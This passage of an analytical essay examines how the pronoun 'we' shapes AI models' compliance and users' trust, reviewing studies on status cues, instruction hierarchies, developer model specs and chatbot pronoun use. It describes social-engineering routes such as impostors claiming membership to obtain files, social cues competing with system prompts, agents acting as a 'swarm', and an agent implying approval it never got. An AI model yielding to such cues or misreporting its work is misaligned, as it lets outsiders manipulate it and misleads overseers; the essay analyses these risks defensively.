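| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.13% | 4.30% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.79% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi | 1.30% | 1.34% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.94% | 3.66% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
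| GPT-5 | 3.15% | 3.71% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The pronoun columns give each pronoun's share of all words spoken. In four of the six models, seniors said "we" more than juniors did, as people of higher rank do. All six models complied more with harmful requests from seniors, by two to four percentage points.

The table gives little support for the idea that seniors get more compliance partly because they say "we". Qwen's seniors and juniors said "we" equally often, but Qwen's compliance still rose by 3.4 points, more than in any model except GPT-4.1. Six models are too few to establish a relationship either way, and the counts of "we" come from different conversations than the harmful requests do. Vijjini and colleagues also did not separate inclusive from exclusive "we".

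Instructions affected the models' compliance and their use of pronouns differently. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to let status affect its response to harmful requests, it complied at most 0.3% of the time, whoever was asking. When they told it to avoid the difference in pronouns, GPT-5 in senior roles still said "we" more, and the gap widened. A role in a prompt can therefore change both how a model talks and what it agrees to do, without the change in how it talks causing the change in what it agrees to do.

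As with people, an experiment would have to vary rank and pronoun independently to show whether "we" works through authority or solidarity. It would suggest authority if "we" worked only when the principal said it, and solidarity if it worked equally well when the teacher did.

### When one agent instructs another

Agents sometimes talk about themselves as a group. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* collects messages and reasoning from an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI agents used the words "swarm" and "collective". The words alone do not show whether the agents helped one another out of shared identity or in the hope of getting help back. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one agent instructs another with "we" in some runs and "you" in others.

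A test of "we" would have to control for other differences in how instructions are worded. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compares ways of writing policies for coding agents. With Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, compliance was 78.0% for direct instructions and 77.2% for instructions that also gave a reason, but only 64.2% for conditional ones, which apply only if something else is true. In another part of the study, Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time with every style, so a test of "we" would be useless on a model like that.

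*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares rules worded with verbs ranging from "must" through "should" to "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 followed the rule almost every time with every verb, but Grok and DeepSeek complied far less when the wording was weaker than a command. Comparing "we should run the tests" with "you must run the tests" is therefore a poor test of "we", because the verb could account for the whole difference in compliance. Agents in the study also largely stopped following the rule when a manager authorised them to ignore it, so the prompts would have to state whether the instruction comes from a supervisor or a peer.

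"We need to run the tests" and "you need to run the tests" may differ in who is supposed to do the work. An agent told "we" might reasonably wait for the sender to run some of the tests, or assume that the sender already has. In a log of completed tasks, either response would look the same as a refusal. Researchers would have to read the agents' replies to tell whether "we" had made them less willing to do the work or less sure that it was theirs.

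## Why would models respond to "we", and when should they?

Friendly wording and group labels changed what models did in several of these experiments. Whether that is a fault depends on the cause. Responding to "we" is sensible if the word is a decent clue that the speaker is a colleague. But if the model responds merely out of habit, anyone can exploit that by changing a pronoun.

### Habit, politeness or inference

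Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation starts with the text that models learn from, in which people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on members of their own group than on strangers. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn that people tend to help after someone says "we". If so, the tendency should exist before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. It should also extend to meaningless groups, because people favour those too. In a 1971 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, people favoured their own side even when they were divided only by which abstract painter they preferred.

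Preference training, in which human annotators reward cooperative answers, could strengthen this habit or create a separate one. A user who says "we" is being friendly, and refusing a friendly person can seem rude. If so, the effect should grow during preference training. It should also be stronger when the user says "we" than when a third party does, because the training rewards pleasing the user. Other kinds of friendliness should have about the same effect.

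A model could also treat "we" as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who writes "we need the payroll file" may be more likely to work at the company than someone who writes "I need the payroll file". A model that reasons this way should stop responding to "we" once it knows who the speaker is, and a meaningless label should have no effect on it.

Meaningless labels affect at least small open models, which followed peers with their own colour label more than peers with the other. This is strong evidence that inference isn't the whole explanation. A copied habit fits the result better, though the models may only have been matching words.

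The evidence from reasoning is harder to interpret. Reasoning removed most of the effect of group labels, which could mean that deliberation corrects a habit. But a model that works through a science question may find the answer itself and so need its peers less, whether or not it was sensible to trust them. A request for help is different, because the model can't work out who is asking by reasoning about chemistry. In the Wharton experiment, the models reasoned first and still helped the sister about twice as often as the stranger.

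Meincke and colleagues take this as a sign that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. Their experiment can't establish that, because all three models had reasoning turned on throughout. A model might have explicitly considered the sister and inferred that she was safer to help than a stranger.

The results on preference training are mixed. Models agreed with "I believe" more than with "they believe", as they would if training had taught them to please the user. But in the sentence-completion experiments, models trained to follow instructions mostly favoured "we" less than models trained only to predict text.

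A habit copied from human text fits the most results, but the other two causes could still contribute. Researchers could separate the three by testing one model before and after preference training, since some developers of open models publish both versions. They would give each version the same requests worded with "we" and with "I", and vary what "we" could reveal about the speaker.

| Change to the experiment | If it is a copied habit | If it is preference training | If it is inference |
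|---|---|---|---|
| Use the version from before preference training | "We" already helps | Little or no effect | Either result is possible |
| Say that a login check has confirmed who is asking | "We" still helps | "We" still helps | No effect |
| Say that impostors use "we" more than staff do | "We" still helps | "We" still helps | "We" hurts |
| Put the request in a forwarded email | "We" still helps | Smaller effect | Depends on what "we" reveals about the sender |

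The prompt about impostors would be the most informative, because only the inference explanation predicts that "we" would reduce compliance. Mentioning impostors could make a model suspicious of everybody, so another version should say that staff use "we" more than impostors do. A model without assistant training may ignore requests, so researchers would have to present each request as the start of a conversation for the model to continue.

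### Social standing against official roles

Developers try to control whose instructions count by giving each message a role. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 100 ordinary writing tasks, to which it added pairs of conflicting instructions, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. One instruction went in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, and the other in the user's message. The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed only the one in the system prompt 10% to 46% of the time on average, depending on the model.

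The researchers then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a chief executive or an intern, the journal *Nature* or a personal blog, and a majority or a minority of people. Among responses that followed exactly one of the two instructions, the table shows the share that followed the one from the source with higher standing.

| Model | System prompt over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
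|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb social hierarchies from ordinary text, and that these hierarchies influence models more than the roles developers add later. That would support the idea of a copied habit. But the social cues had less effect than the comparison with the system prompt suggests. The researchers swapped which instruction had the higher rank, so a score near 50% means that rank made no difference. Qwen barely distinguished the chief executive from the intern, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often. Only the majority's instruction had a clear advantage in all three models.

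The system prompt also had a disadvantage, because the competing instruction was in the same message as the task. The experiment never set a chief executive's instruction in the user's message against one in the system prompt. It therefore compares the strength of social cues and roles, but does not show a social cue overriding a role. It also did not test "we" or group membership. The closest condition was the majority, where the prompt described wide agreement but did not include the model in it.

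Siqi Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025) looked for the difference inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 120,000 similar prompts. Zeng trained simple classifiers to predict which instruction the model would follow from its internal state just before it answered. The classifiers for the three social conflicts relied on similar features, while the one for system and user prompts relied on different ones. This result fits the idea that the model learned social rank from text and official roles from later training. But a system prompt is also a separate message, so the difference in layout could have produced it.

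Zeng then tried to make the model obey the system prompt as readily as it obeyed a majority, by adding the average difference between the two kinds of internal state. The model seemed to follow instructions more closely, whichever role they came from. This is only weak evidence, because the main test used a single question, about the capital of China, and random changes to the internal state also had some effect.

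Better training can strengthen official roles. *Control Illusion* tested models from around 2024, and *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) describes training models to reason about which instruction has priority. This training improved results on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points and reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 20 points. *Control Illusion* had found a sign of this in GPT-4o, which mentioned the conflict in 12% of its responses and, when it did, followed only the lower-priority instruction less than 1% of the time.

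### How much "we" reveals

Suppose that a model did treat "we" purely as evidence. It would still learn very little. Imagine that 1,000 people ask an agent for a company's files and that 900 of them have permission. Of those 900, 60% say "we", and so do 50% of the other 100. The agent gets 540 "we" requests from people with permission and 50 from people without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who says "we" has permission is:

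(0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.54 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 91.5%

The agent was already 90% sure before it saw the pronoun. The numbers are invented, but "we" is weak evidence whenever impostors use it nearly as often as colleagues do.

A claim the agent can check is far more useful. Suppose the person gives a project ticket number, which the agent looks up in the company's records. If 80% of people with permission can give a matching number, and only 2% of the others can, a match raises the probability that the person has permission from 90% to 99.7%. A match is also informative when most of the people asking are impostors.

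| Share of people with permission | After "we" | After a matching ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 81.6% |

Whether 1.5 percentage points should change the agent's decision depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that the person has permission, helping is worthwhile on average when the harm of helping an impostor is less than p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit of helping a colleague. At 90%, the harm can be up to 9 times the benefit. After "we", it can be up to 10.8 times, and after a matching ticket, up to 360 times. "We" should change the decision only when the harm is between 9 and 10.8 times the benefit, which will be rare. Helping a stranger with a report does almost no harm, so the agent should help even without a "we". Sending the payroll file to an impostor could do far more harm than sending it to a colleague does good, so the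 agent should ask for better evidence even if the person says "we".

Impostors can also adapt. If agents started to reward "we", all 100 people without permission could begin using it, and the probability that someone who says "we" has permission would fall to 84%, lower than before the agent saw the word. They would find it harder to invent a ticket number that matches the company's records.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* applies similar logic to whole systems. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A false "we" can provide the influence, but if the software requires confirmation before any file leaves the company, the attack can fail even when the model treats the claim as true.

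### What developers tell models about such claims

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, so opening a message with "we at OpenAI need you to" does not give it OpenAI's authority.

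The ranking also limits what other agents can ask for. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, and messages from other agents often reach a model as one or the other. The revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. Mowshowitz notes a new rule that the model should not delegate a task to get around a restriction. An agent that is not allowed to delete a file should therefore not ask a teammate to delete it, however closely the two are working together.

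The revised Spec leaves room for models to treat "we" as a clue to what someone wants, because a new subsection says models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. According to Mowshowitz, it also warns against overgeneralising from context or letting it override the details of a request.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. But it is specific about claims of affiliation. By default, Claude should assume it is not talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. Claude should also be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions to be more cautious, because a stranger who falsely claims to be a colleague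 does little damage by asking Claude to avoid swearing.

The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might send a message and choosing the best response across all of them. This is close to the calculation about the company's files. Some requests are safe enough to grant even if most senders mean harm, while others are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

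An AI agent in the role of a user or developer can give Claude instructions, just as a human in that role can. Claude should treat other agents as colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, but should treat instructions from agents without such a role only as information. If one of them says that a manager has approved something, Claude should treat this only as a report that approval was given. Anthropic also asks Claude not to go along with a group of agents that is drifting towards something harmful, even if the group consists of its own copies, so "we're all Claude" is not a reason to comply.

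### Why suspicion would be a mistake

None of this makes "we" a warning sign, because real teams use it constantly. In the example of the company's files, 590 people said "we" and 540 of them had permission. An agent that refused them all would turn away nearly 11 colleagues for every impostor it stopped. A model that merely questioned every "we" would still be tiresome to work with, like a new employee who asks each colleague to prove they are on the team.

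An agent that ignores "we" as evidence of permission loses much less. It falls back from 91.5% to 90% and makes almost all the same decisions. It can still use the word to understand the task. For example, "We need to finish the report" suggests that other people are involved and may have their own drafts. Such an agent would serve honest users about as well as one that trusted every "we".

A better argument for letting social cues influence models is that developers could use them too. Geng and colleagues call such cues double-edged because they might make models easier to control as well as manipulate. If models respond more to a majority of experts than to a system prompt, a developer might phrase a safety rule as something most experts recommend, but anyone else can use the same phrasing. Training models to respect the source of an instruction seems safer than competing with attackers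 over wording.

### When developers appeal to a shared goal

Developers also appeal to goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) begins with a list of what "we believe" AI should be, including fair, safe and freely available. This "we" is exclusive. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal, not as one that its models should pursue autonomously, and the 2025 Spec calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". The October 2026 revision also removed a section that told the model to love humanity. OpenAI described the deletions as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style and would have given that instruction a higher priority.

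Anthropic comes closer to a true claim of a shared goal. In the constitution, it says it would like Claude to share its concern that the world gets through the arrival of very powerful AI safely, and it explains why at length. A similar statement from a user who then asked for a favour would look like a persuasion technique.

Models have good reasons to give more weight to a developer's appeal to a shared mission than to the same appeal in a private message. The developer controls the training, so the source of its appeal is clear, while a message could come from anyone. The developer's appeal is also public, so outsiders can read and criticise it. It applies to every conversation, whereas a private message is usually a request for one thing, often an exception.

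However, they do not show that the goal is actually shared. A model in training has no opportunity to decline, so it has made no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Bratman's account of shared intention does not cover the relationship either, because the developer has authority over the model. Training may well give the model the goal, but then the developer has partly produced the agreement it appeals to.

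Giving a model a goal could also create a weakness. If a model cares about a safe transition to powerful AI, a stranger can argue that some forbidden action would help achieve it, much as the anti-censorship appeal invoked freedom and privacy. A model that only follows a ranking of instructions is less vulnerable to this argument, but has less to guide it in situations the instructions don't cover. In its constitution, Anthropic limits the danger by asking Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even when Anthropic makes them, so sharing the company's goal is not a reason to obey whoever invokes it.

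Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such training makes models more responsive to strangers' claims to share their goals. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same rules, one with the developer's appeals to a common purpose and one with the rules stated as orders. They could then give both copies the same requests, with and without "we both want AI to go well". If the phrase increased compliance more in the first copy, that would show that the developer's appeals had made the stranger's more effective.

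## Does an assistant's own "we" change what users believe and do?

AI models also say "we" to people. An assistant helping with a broken spreadsheet might write "Let's see where we went wrong", although only the user made the mistake. That could make the assistant seem friendlier or more human and, separately, make the user readier to accept its next suggestion. Recent experiments mostly measure how people rate an assistant. Some of the clearest evidence on whether a claimed bond makes people follow a machine's advice comes from experiments with simple scripted programs, done long before current models existed.

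### A team name or a shared evaluation

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, gave 56 students a puzzle about surviving in a desert. Each student ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and a bottle of salt tablets, by their importance for survival. The student then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was a scrambled version of the student's. If a student put an item second, for example, the computer put it fifth. All the students therefore faced the same amount of disagreement and read the same comments from the computer.

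The researchers told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and told the others that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half that their evaluation would depend on their own work alone. The team name implies that the student and the computer belong to the same group. The shared evaluation, which Nass and colleagues call interdependence, is closer to a common goal because it gives the student a stake in how well the computer does.

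The table shows effect sizes in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics assuming equal group sizes. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The statistics for the team name do not show the direction of its effects.

| Measure | Team name | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Feeling similar to the computer | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Feeling cooperative | 0.04 | 1.41 |
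| Feeling open to influence | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Rated quality of the computer's information | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Rated friendliness of the information | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Moving towards the computer's ranking | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Students who expected the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates and changed their answers more to match it. The effects of the team name were all small and not statistically significant. Nass and colleagues suggest that a shared identity may work only when it makes people feel they depend on each other.

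They also argue that the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the name, because the estimates for it were so close to zero. That argument is weak because, with 28 students in each half, every estimate in the table has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, so the name could have had a moderate effect on conformity. The evidence for an effect of the shared evaluation is stronger, since that effect appeared on all seven measures.

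It is less clear why the shared evaluation worked. Students who expect the same mark as a computer have a practical reason to pay attention to it, and some may have guessed that matching rankings would look better than different ones. Those reasons could have moved them towards the computer's answers without any team feeling. The experiment shows that the shared evaluation increased both team feeling and conformity, but not that one caused the other.

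When an assistant says "we're a team", the phrase works like the team name. "We both need this to work" is more like the shared evaluation, but the assistant has no grade or job at stake, and a user may know that. The students heard about the evaluation from the experimenter, who was in a position to know. Nass and colleagues note that people already depend on computers for almost any task, so a designer could get the effects of teamwork by making that dependence more noticeable. An assistant could do this without "we", for example by reminding a user that a calculation will be only as good as the data they provide.

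### When a team label backfires

Later experiments on labels had conflicting results. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, thought the blue team was a poor copy of the methods psychologists use to form groups of people, so they followed those methods more closely. They had 60 Australian students work alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included computers. Students with a lot of computer experience enjoyed the tasks more in either kind of team than alone. But when the team included a computer, they rated its information lower, felt less influenced by it, and gave final answers less like the computer's than experienced students in the other two groups did. Inexperienced students showed none of these effects.

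Johnson and Gardner relate this to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. If that is right, people hold a machine to a higher standard when it is a teammate. This result is weak evidence, because dividing 60 students by both team and experience leaves an average of only ten per group.

The stronger effect on experienced users is surprising, since they should know best that a computer is a machine. Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice makes using a computer automatic, so experienced users respond to human-like cues without thinking. They had found earlier that flattery from a computer also worked better on experienced users.

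In *Persuasive computing*, Xu and Lombard (2017) found the opposite for labels. People who shared a colour with several computer agents identified with them as a group, which made people conform more to the agents and trust them more. Compliance also depended on how much the agents felt like real people. The result may differ from the blue-team result because of the number of machines. Several agents of one colour look like a group that a person could join, whereas a person and one computer may look like a user and a tool.

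Robots can express a team identity through their behaviour as well. Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018), in *Group-based Emotions in Teams of Humans and Robots*, had two people play the card game Sueca, each with a robot partner. One robot reacted on behalf of its team. If its human partner played badly, it expressed shame, as though the team had made the mistake. The other robot reacted as an individual and reproached its partner for the same mistake. People liked the robot with team emotions more, identified more with their team and trusted it more.

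The result is relevant to "we" because the robot treated its partner's mistake as shared. But as with Hussein and Tormala's work on "we" and "you" in disagreements, people may have disliked the reproach more than they liked the solidarity. The reported benefits are also ratings, so they do not show that players took more advice from the robot.

In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), two samples of about 1,000 Americans imagined joining a work team at a new job. They identified less with the team if it included a robot. Imagining a robot colleague is different from working with one, but the result suggests that some users would resist an assistant's claim to be part of the team.

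### What chatbot pronoun studies tested

These experiments all varied a label, a shared interest or a robot's emotions. *Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing the pronoun itself. The researchers collected answers that three tourist advisers in Flagstaff, Arizona, had typed to visitors, and rewrote them in the style of a set of practice dialogues for people learning English. The rewritten answers had more first-person pronouns, but they also differed in many other ways. The researchers then showed 178 people pairs of original and rewritten answers, told them that both came from a chatbot, and asked which was more appropriate, more credible or better overall.

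People generally chose the original. Chaves and colleagues used the 4,718 choices to estimate which features of the wording people liked, and concluded that they liked first-person pronouns and preferred "we" to "I". They think "I" makes a chatbot sound as if it has its own opinions, while "we" makes it sound like the representative of an organisation, such as a visitor centre, whose knowledge makes the answer more credible.

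The evidence that people prefer "we" to "I" is thin. The software counted the two words as a single feature, so the statistics could not separate them. Chaves and colleagues inferred the preference partly because "I" often appeared with "would", which people seemed to dislike. They also interviewed 12 people in a laboratory. One thought a chatbot's "I" sounded like pandering. Another found "We have 50 miles of trails" more personable than "There are 50 miles of trails", but that compares "we" with no pronoun, not with "I".

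Chaves and colleagues also appear to have read some of their results backwards. Their model, as they describe it, predicts whether people will choose the rewritten answer based on how much more often each feature appears in the original. A positive weight should therefore mean that people were more likely to choose the rewritten answer when the original had more of the feature, which would suggest that they disliked it. The weight for first-person pronouns is positive, but the researchers conclude that people liked them. Unless they entered the numbers differently from how they describe, the results suggest that people disliked first-person pronouns and preferred chatbots to say "you" more, not less.

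That reversal would bring them into line with Qu, Zhou and Chen (2022). In *The effect of personal pronouns on users and the social role*, they found that people prefer conversational agents to use "you". They combined three patterns of pronoun use by the agent with three by the user, and collected ratings, forced choices and interviews. Users and agents also tended to converge in the pronouns they used. "You" can make a reply feel personal without claiming that the user and the agent have anything in common. But a preference for "you" doesn't show whether people would rather an agent call itself "we" or "I".

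In *The Effects of Pronoun Usage and Context on Human Psychological Consequences*, Zhang, Huang and Tan (2025) consider an agent's pronouns together with the conversation's context. Of these three studies, only the one on tourism clearly used "we" in its material, and it did not test "we" separately from "I".

The "we" in "We have 50 miles of trails" is also exclusive. It refers to Flagstaff but not the tourist, much like the "we" of the retailers whose customers preferred "I" in the research by Packard and colleagues. Neither result shows how people would respond to an inclusive "we", as in "Let's plan your hike".

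### Warmth and claims of a relationship

If an inclusive "we" works by making an assistant seem warm, experiments on warmth give some idea of its effects. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most about 20 years old, talk to Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the prompt set the model's warmth and competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each person had 18 interactions, two with each combination, on a topic such as biology or relationship advice. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose from the minimal to the maximal level.

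| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 1.31 | No significant effect |
| Similarity to the user | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.53 | 3.02 |

Warmth made the model seem more human and more like the user, and made users feel closer to it. But competence affected trust about four times as much as warmth did. If "we" adds a little warmth, it should affect how people feel about an assistant more than whether they believe it. Raising warmth from medium to maximal did not significantly change how human the model seemed or how much users trusted it, so an assistant that is already friendly may gain little from adding "we".

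The other 57 people talked to versions with different kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the model showed more understanding of what the user was feeling, but not when it expressed more of the feeling itself. Both kinds of empathy made the model seem more human. "We're in this together" is arguably closer to sharing a feeling than to understanding one, so it might make an assistant seem more human without making it more trusted.

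An assistant can also be too friendly. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot showed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or claiming a relationship with the user. One way it claimed a relationship was by calling the user "dear" or "honey". In others, it behaved normally, stressed that it was an AI, or dismissed the user's feelings.

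A representative sample of 628 Americans rated the conversations, and then 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria did the same. Companionship behaviours made both groups like the chatbot less and have less confidence in its abilities. In the larger study, these behaviours also made the chatbot seem less human. The effects were stronger among women and older people. Anthis and colleagues attribute these average effects to particular behaviours, so the averages do not show how much harm the relationship claims did by themselves.

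This seems to contradict the results on warmth, possibly because the two experiments used different starting points. Kadambi and colleagues compared a warm model with one told to show as little warmth as possible, while Anthis and colleagues compared companionable chatbots with a normal one, which was probably already polite. Warmth might help up to an ordinary level of friendliness and then stop helping or start to hurt.

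Another difference is that people in the warmth experiment talked to the model themselves, while the raters read simulated conversations they weren't part of. Overhearing a stranger call someone "honey" can be unpleasant even if that person enjoys it. Similarly, the "we" in these conversations didn't include the raters, so their ratings may exaggerate how much users themselves would mind it.

The effect of an assistant's "we" probably depends on how much shared work or history it implies. "Let's check row 12" is accurate when the user and the assistant are both working on the spreadsheet, but "We've come so far together" in a first conversation implies a history that doesn't exist. The simulated conversations, and the finding that Aetna's customers responded worse to "we" than to "you and Aetna", give some reason to expect that users would dislike the second sentence, but little reason to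 expect trouble from the first. "Honey" is also much more intimate than "we", so its effects would probably be larger.

### Whom do users include in their own "we"?

An assistant's way of talking can affect how people talk to each other afterwards. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either empathic or formal. Some of the AI's language carried over when the participants then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer. In a second experiment, teams of three or four people solved a problem with a voice assistant. Exposure to the assistant affected the words the team shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. Such effects appeared even when people reported little trust in the AI.

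If people pick up an assistant's words, they might also pick up its "we", especially since users and agents tend to converge on pronouns. A user who starts by asking "Can you fix this?" might later ask "Have we fixed it?" This could happen even if the user didn't believe the assistant was a colleague.

Riedl and colleagues use pronouns as one measure of cohesion, along with surveys, because earlier research found that groups that use them often tend to trust one another more. But researchers can't tell from a count of "we" whether the word includes the assistant. "We should ask it" clearly leaves the assistant out, while "we solved it" could mean the people alone or the people and the assistant. If a team says "we" more often after an assistant joins, the people may have come to see the assistant as a member, or they may only have grown closer to one another. To tell the difference, researchers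 would have to read each "we" in context or ask the speakers whom they meant.

Some uses of "we" include other people but exclude AI, as "our" does in "AI could take our jobs". *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links using "we" rather than "I" to seeing AI as a greater threat, and proposes "scope expansion" as an explanation. One way to understand this is that a threat to "our jobs" affects far more people than a threat to "my job".

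People who see AI as part of themselves may react differently. In *Beyond Overlap*, people who identified more with AI saw it as less of a threat, but only if they also scored fairly high on a scale of how much they included AI in their sense of self. Among people with very low scores, those who identified more with AI saw it as more of a threat. These are correlations, so they don't show that an assistant could make anyone feel safer by saying "we". People who already feel comfortable with AI may be more willing to include it in their sense of self.

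### Liking an assistant and taking its advice

Ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do. Johnson and Gardner note that participants in experiments on social responses to computers often deny afterwards that they would ever respond to a machine socially, even when they have just done so. Asking users whether an assistant's "we" influenced them would therefore reveal little. Riedl and colleagues also found that influence can occur despite low trust, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

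The desert puzzle measured behaviour better, by comparing each student's rankings before and after the computer's advice. A similar method would work with a current assistant and questions that have numerical answers. Suppose a user guesses that a repair will cost £400, the assistant estimates £600, and the user settles on £500. The user has moved halfway, so the weight given to the advice is:

(500 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 0.5

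Researchers could randomly assign users to an assistant that says "Let's put our estimate at £600" or one that says "I'd put the estimate at £600", then compare the average weight each group gives to the advice. If "we" improved users' ratings of the assistant but the average weight was 0.5 in both groups, it would have made the assistant more pleasant without making it more persuasive.

The assistant should also give some wrong answers, so that the experiment can show whether "we" has the same effect on users when the advice is wrong. Following advice more is good for users when the advice is right. "Our estimate" might be especially risky when it is wrong, because disagreeing with it could feel like going back on a joint answer. But "our" might also remind users that they are partly responsible for the answer, and make them check it more carefully.

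The 1996 results can't show which is more likely. The students had never worked with the computer before, and it gave a fixed set of comments about 12 objects. A current assistant can answer follow-up questions, defend its estimate and refer to earlier work with the same user. That history could make its "we" more believable, but users who have seen the assistant make mistakes might be harder to persuade.

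## Should assistants avoid "we"?

Alexandra Urakova, a researcher at Tampere University in Finland, asked ChatGPT for a minor grammar check. It made the correction and added, "In English, we say it this way." Urakova's essay *When AI Says ‘We’* calls the "we" uncanny because a person who says it is normally one of the language's speakers. Urakova wonders whether ChatGPT would also say "we" for Italian speakers if someone asked in Italian, and whether it would correct native speakers in their own language, contrasting its "we" with their "you".

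ChatGPT may only have been following a conversational habit, as users do when they thank it. Urakova considers this defence but thinks the phrase did more, because it gave ChatGPT a teacher's authority over the language. "English speakers say it this way" would have given it much of the same authority. The particular problem with "we" is that it implies ChatGPT is one of those speakers.

### Whom an assistant can include

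In its most ordinary use, "we" means the user and the assistant, as in "Let's check row 12". In *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, Maeda (2025) put about 100 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot and found less ordinary uses. In one prompt, an imaginary user was too tired to work and wanted advice and comfort. Gemini began its answer with "Let's tackle this together". Claude mentioned the "ups and downs in our motivation and energy levels". The word "our" counts Claude as human, although Claude had told Maeda in another conversation that it had no human-like feelings. Maeda chose the examples to illustrate a range of human-like language, so they don't show how often assistants write this way.

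An assistant's "we" can also mean the developer that trained it or the company that deploys it, and users can easily confuse the two. If a shop's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and writes "we can't discuss that", the rule could come from either company. "We" can also mean the speakers of a language, AI models in general ("we language models sometimes invent quotations"), or the writer and readers of an explanation ("we see that x is 2").

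A model may say "we" even if its developers didn't plan it. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the human-like features developers add on purpose, such as a name or a voice, from those a model picks up because people wrote its training text. People who write about tiredness say "our motivation", and a model trained on their writing may do the same.

### Replacing "we" with a list

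One way to check a "we" is to replace it with a list of everyone it includes, then ask whether the sentence is still true and whether those people agreed. Agreement matters for decisions, promises and opinions, but not for plain facts. For example, "we've decided to cancel" requires a decision from each person on the list, or from someone entitled to decide for them.

| Sentence | Who is on the list | Does it pass? | Rewrite |
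|---|---|---|---|
| "In English, we say 'interested in'." | English speakers and the assistant | Doubtful | "English speakers say 'interested in'." |
| "We shipped the fix." | The assistant and an engineer, Priya | Only if Priya took part | "I released the fix at 02:10. Nobody has reviewed it." |
| "We at the company can refund you." | The company's staff and the assistant | Only if the company allows the refund and the promise | "The company's policy allows a refund. I've sent your request to the billing team." |
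| "As humans, we find change hard." | All humans and the assistant | No | "People often find change hard." |
| "We see that x is 2." | The assistant and the reader | Yes, if the reader can follow the working | None needed |
| "We don't answer questions like that." | Unclear | Not until someone says whose rule it is | "OpenAI trained me not to answer questions like that." |

Suppose a coding agent wrote and released the fix while Priya was asleep. Her colleagues will probably read "we shipped the fix" to mean that somebody checked it. A musician who says "we" about a solo song is only being modest, but the agent's "we" implies an approval that nobody gave. The rewrite is longer because it adds what the team most needs to know, which is that nobody has approved the fix.

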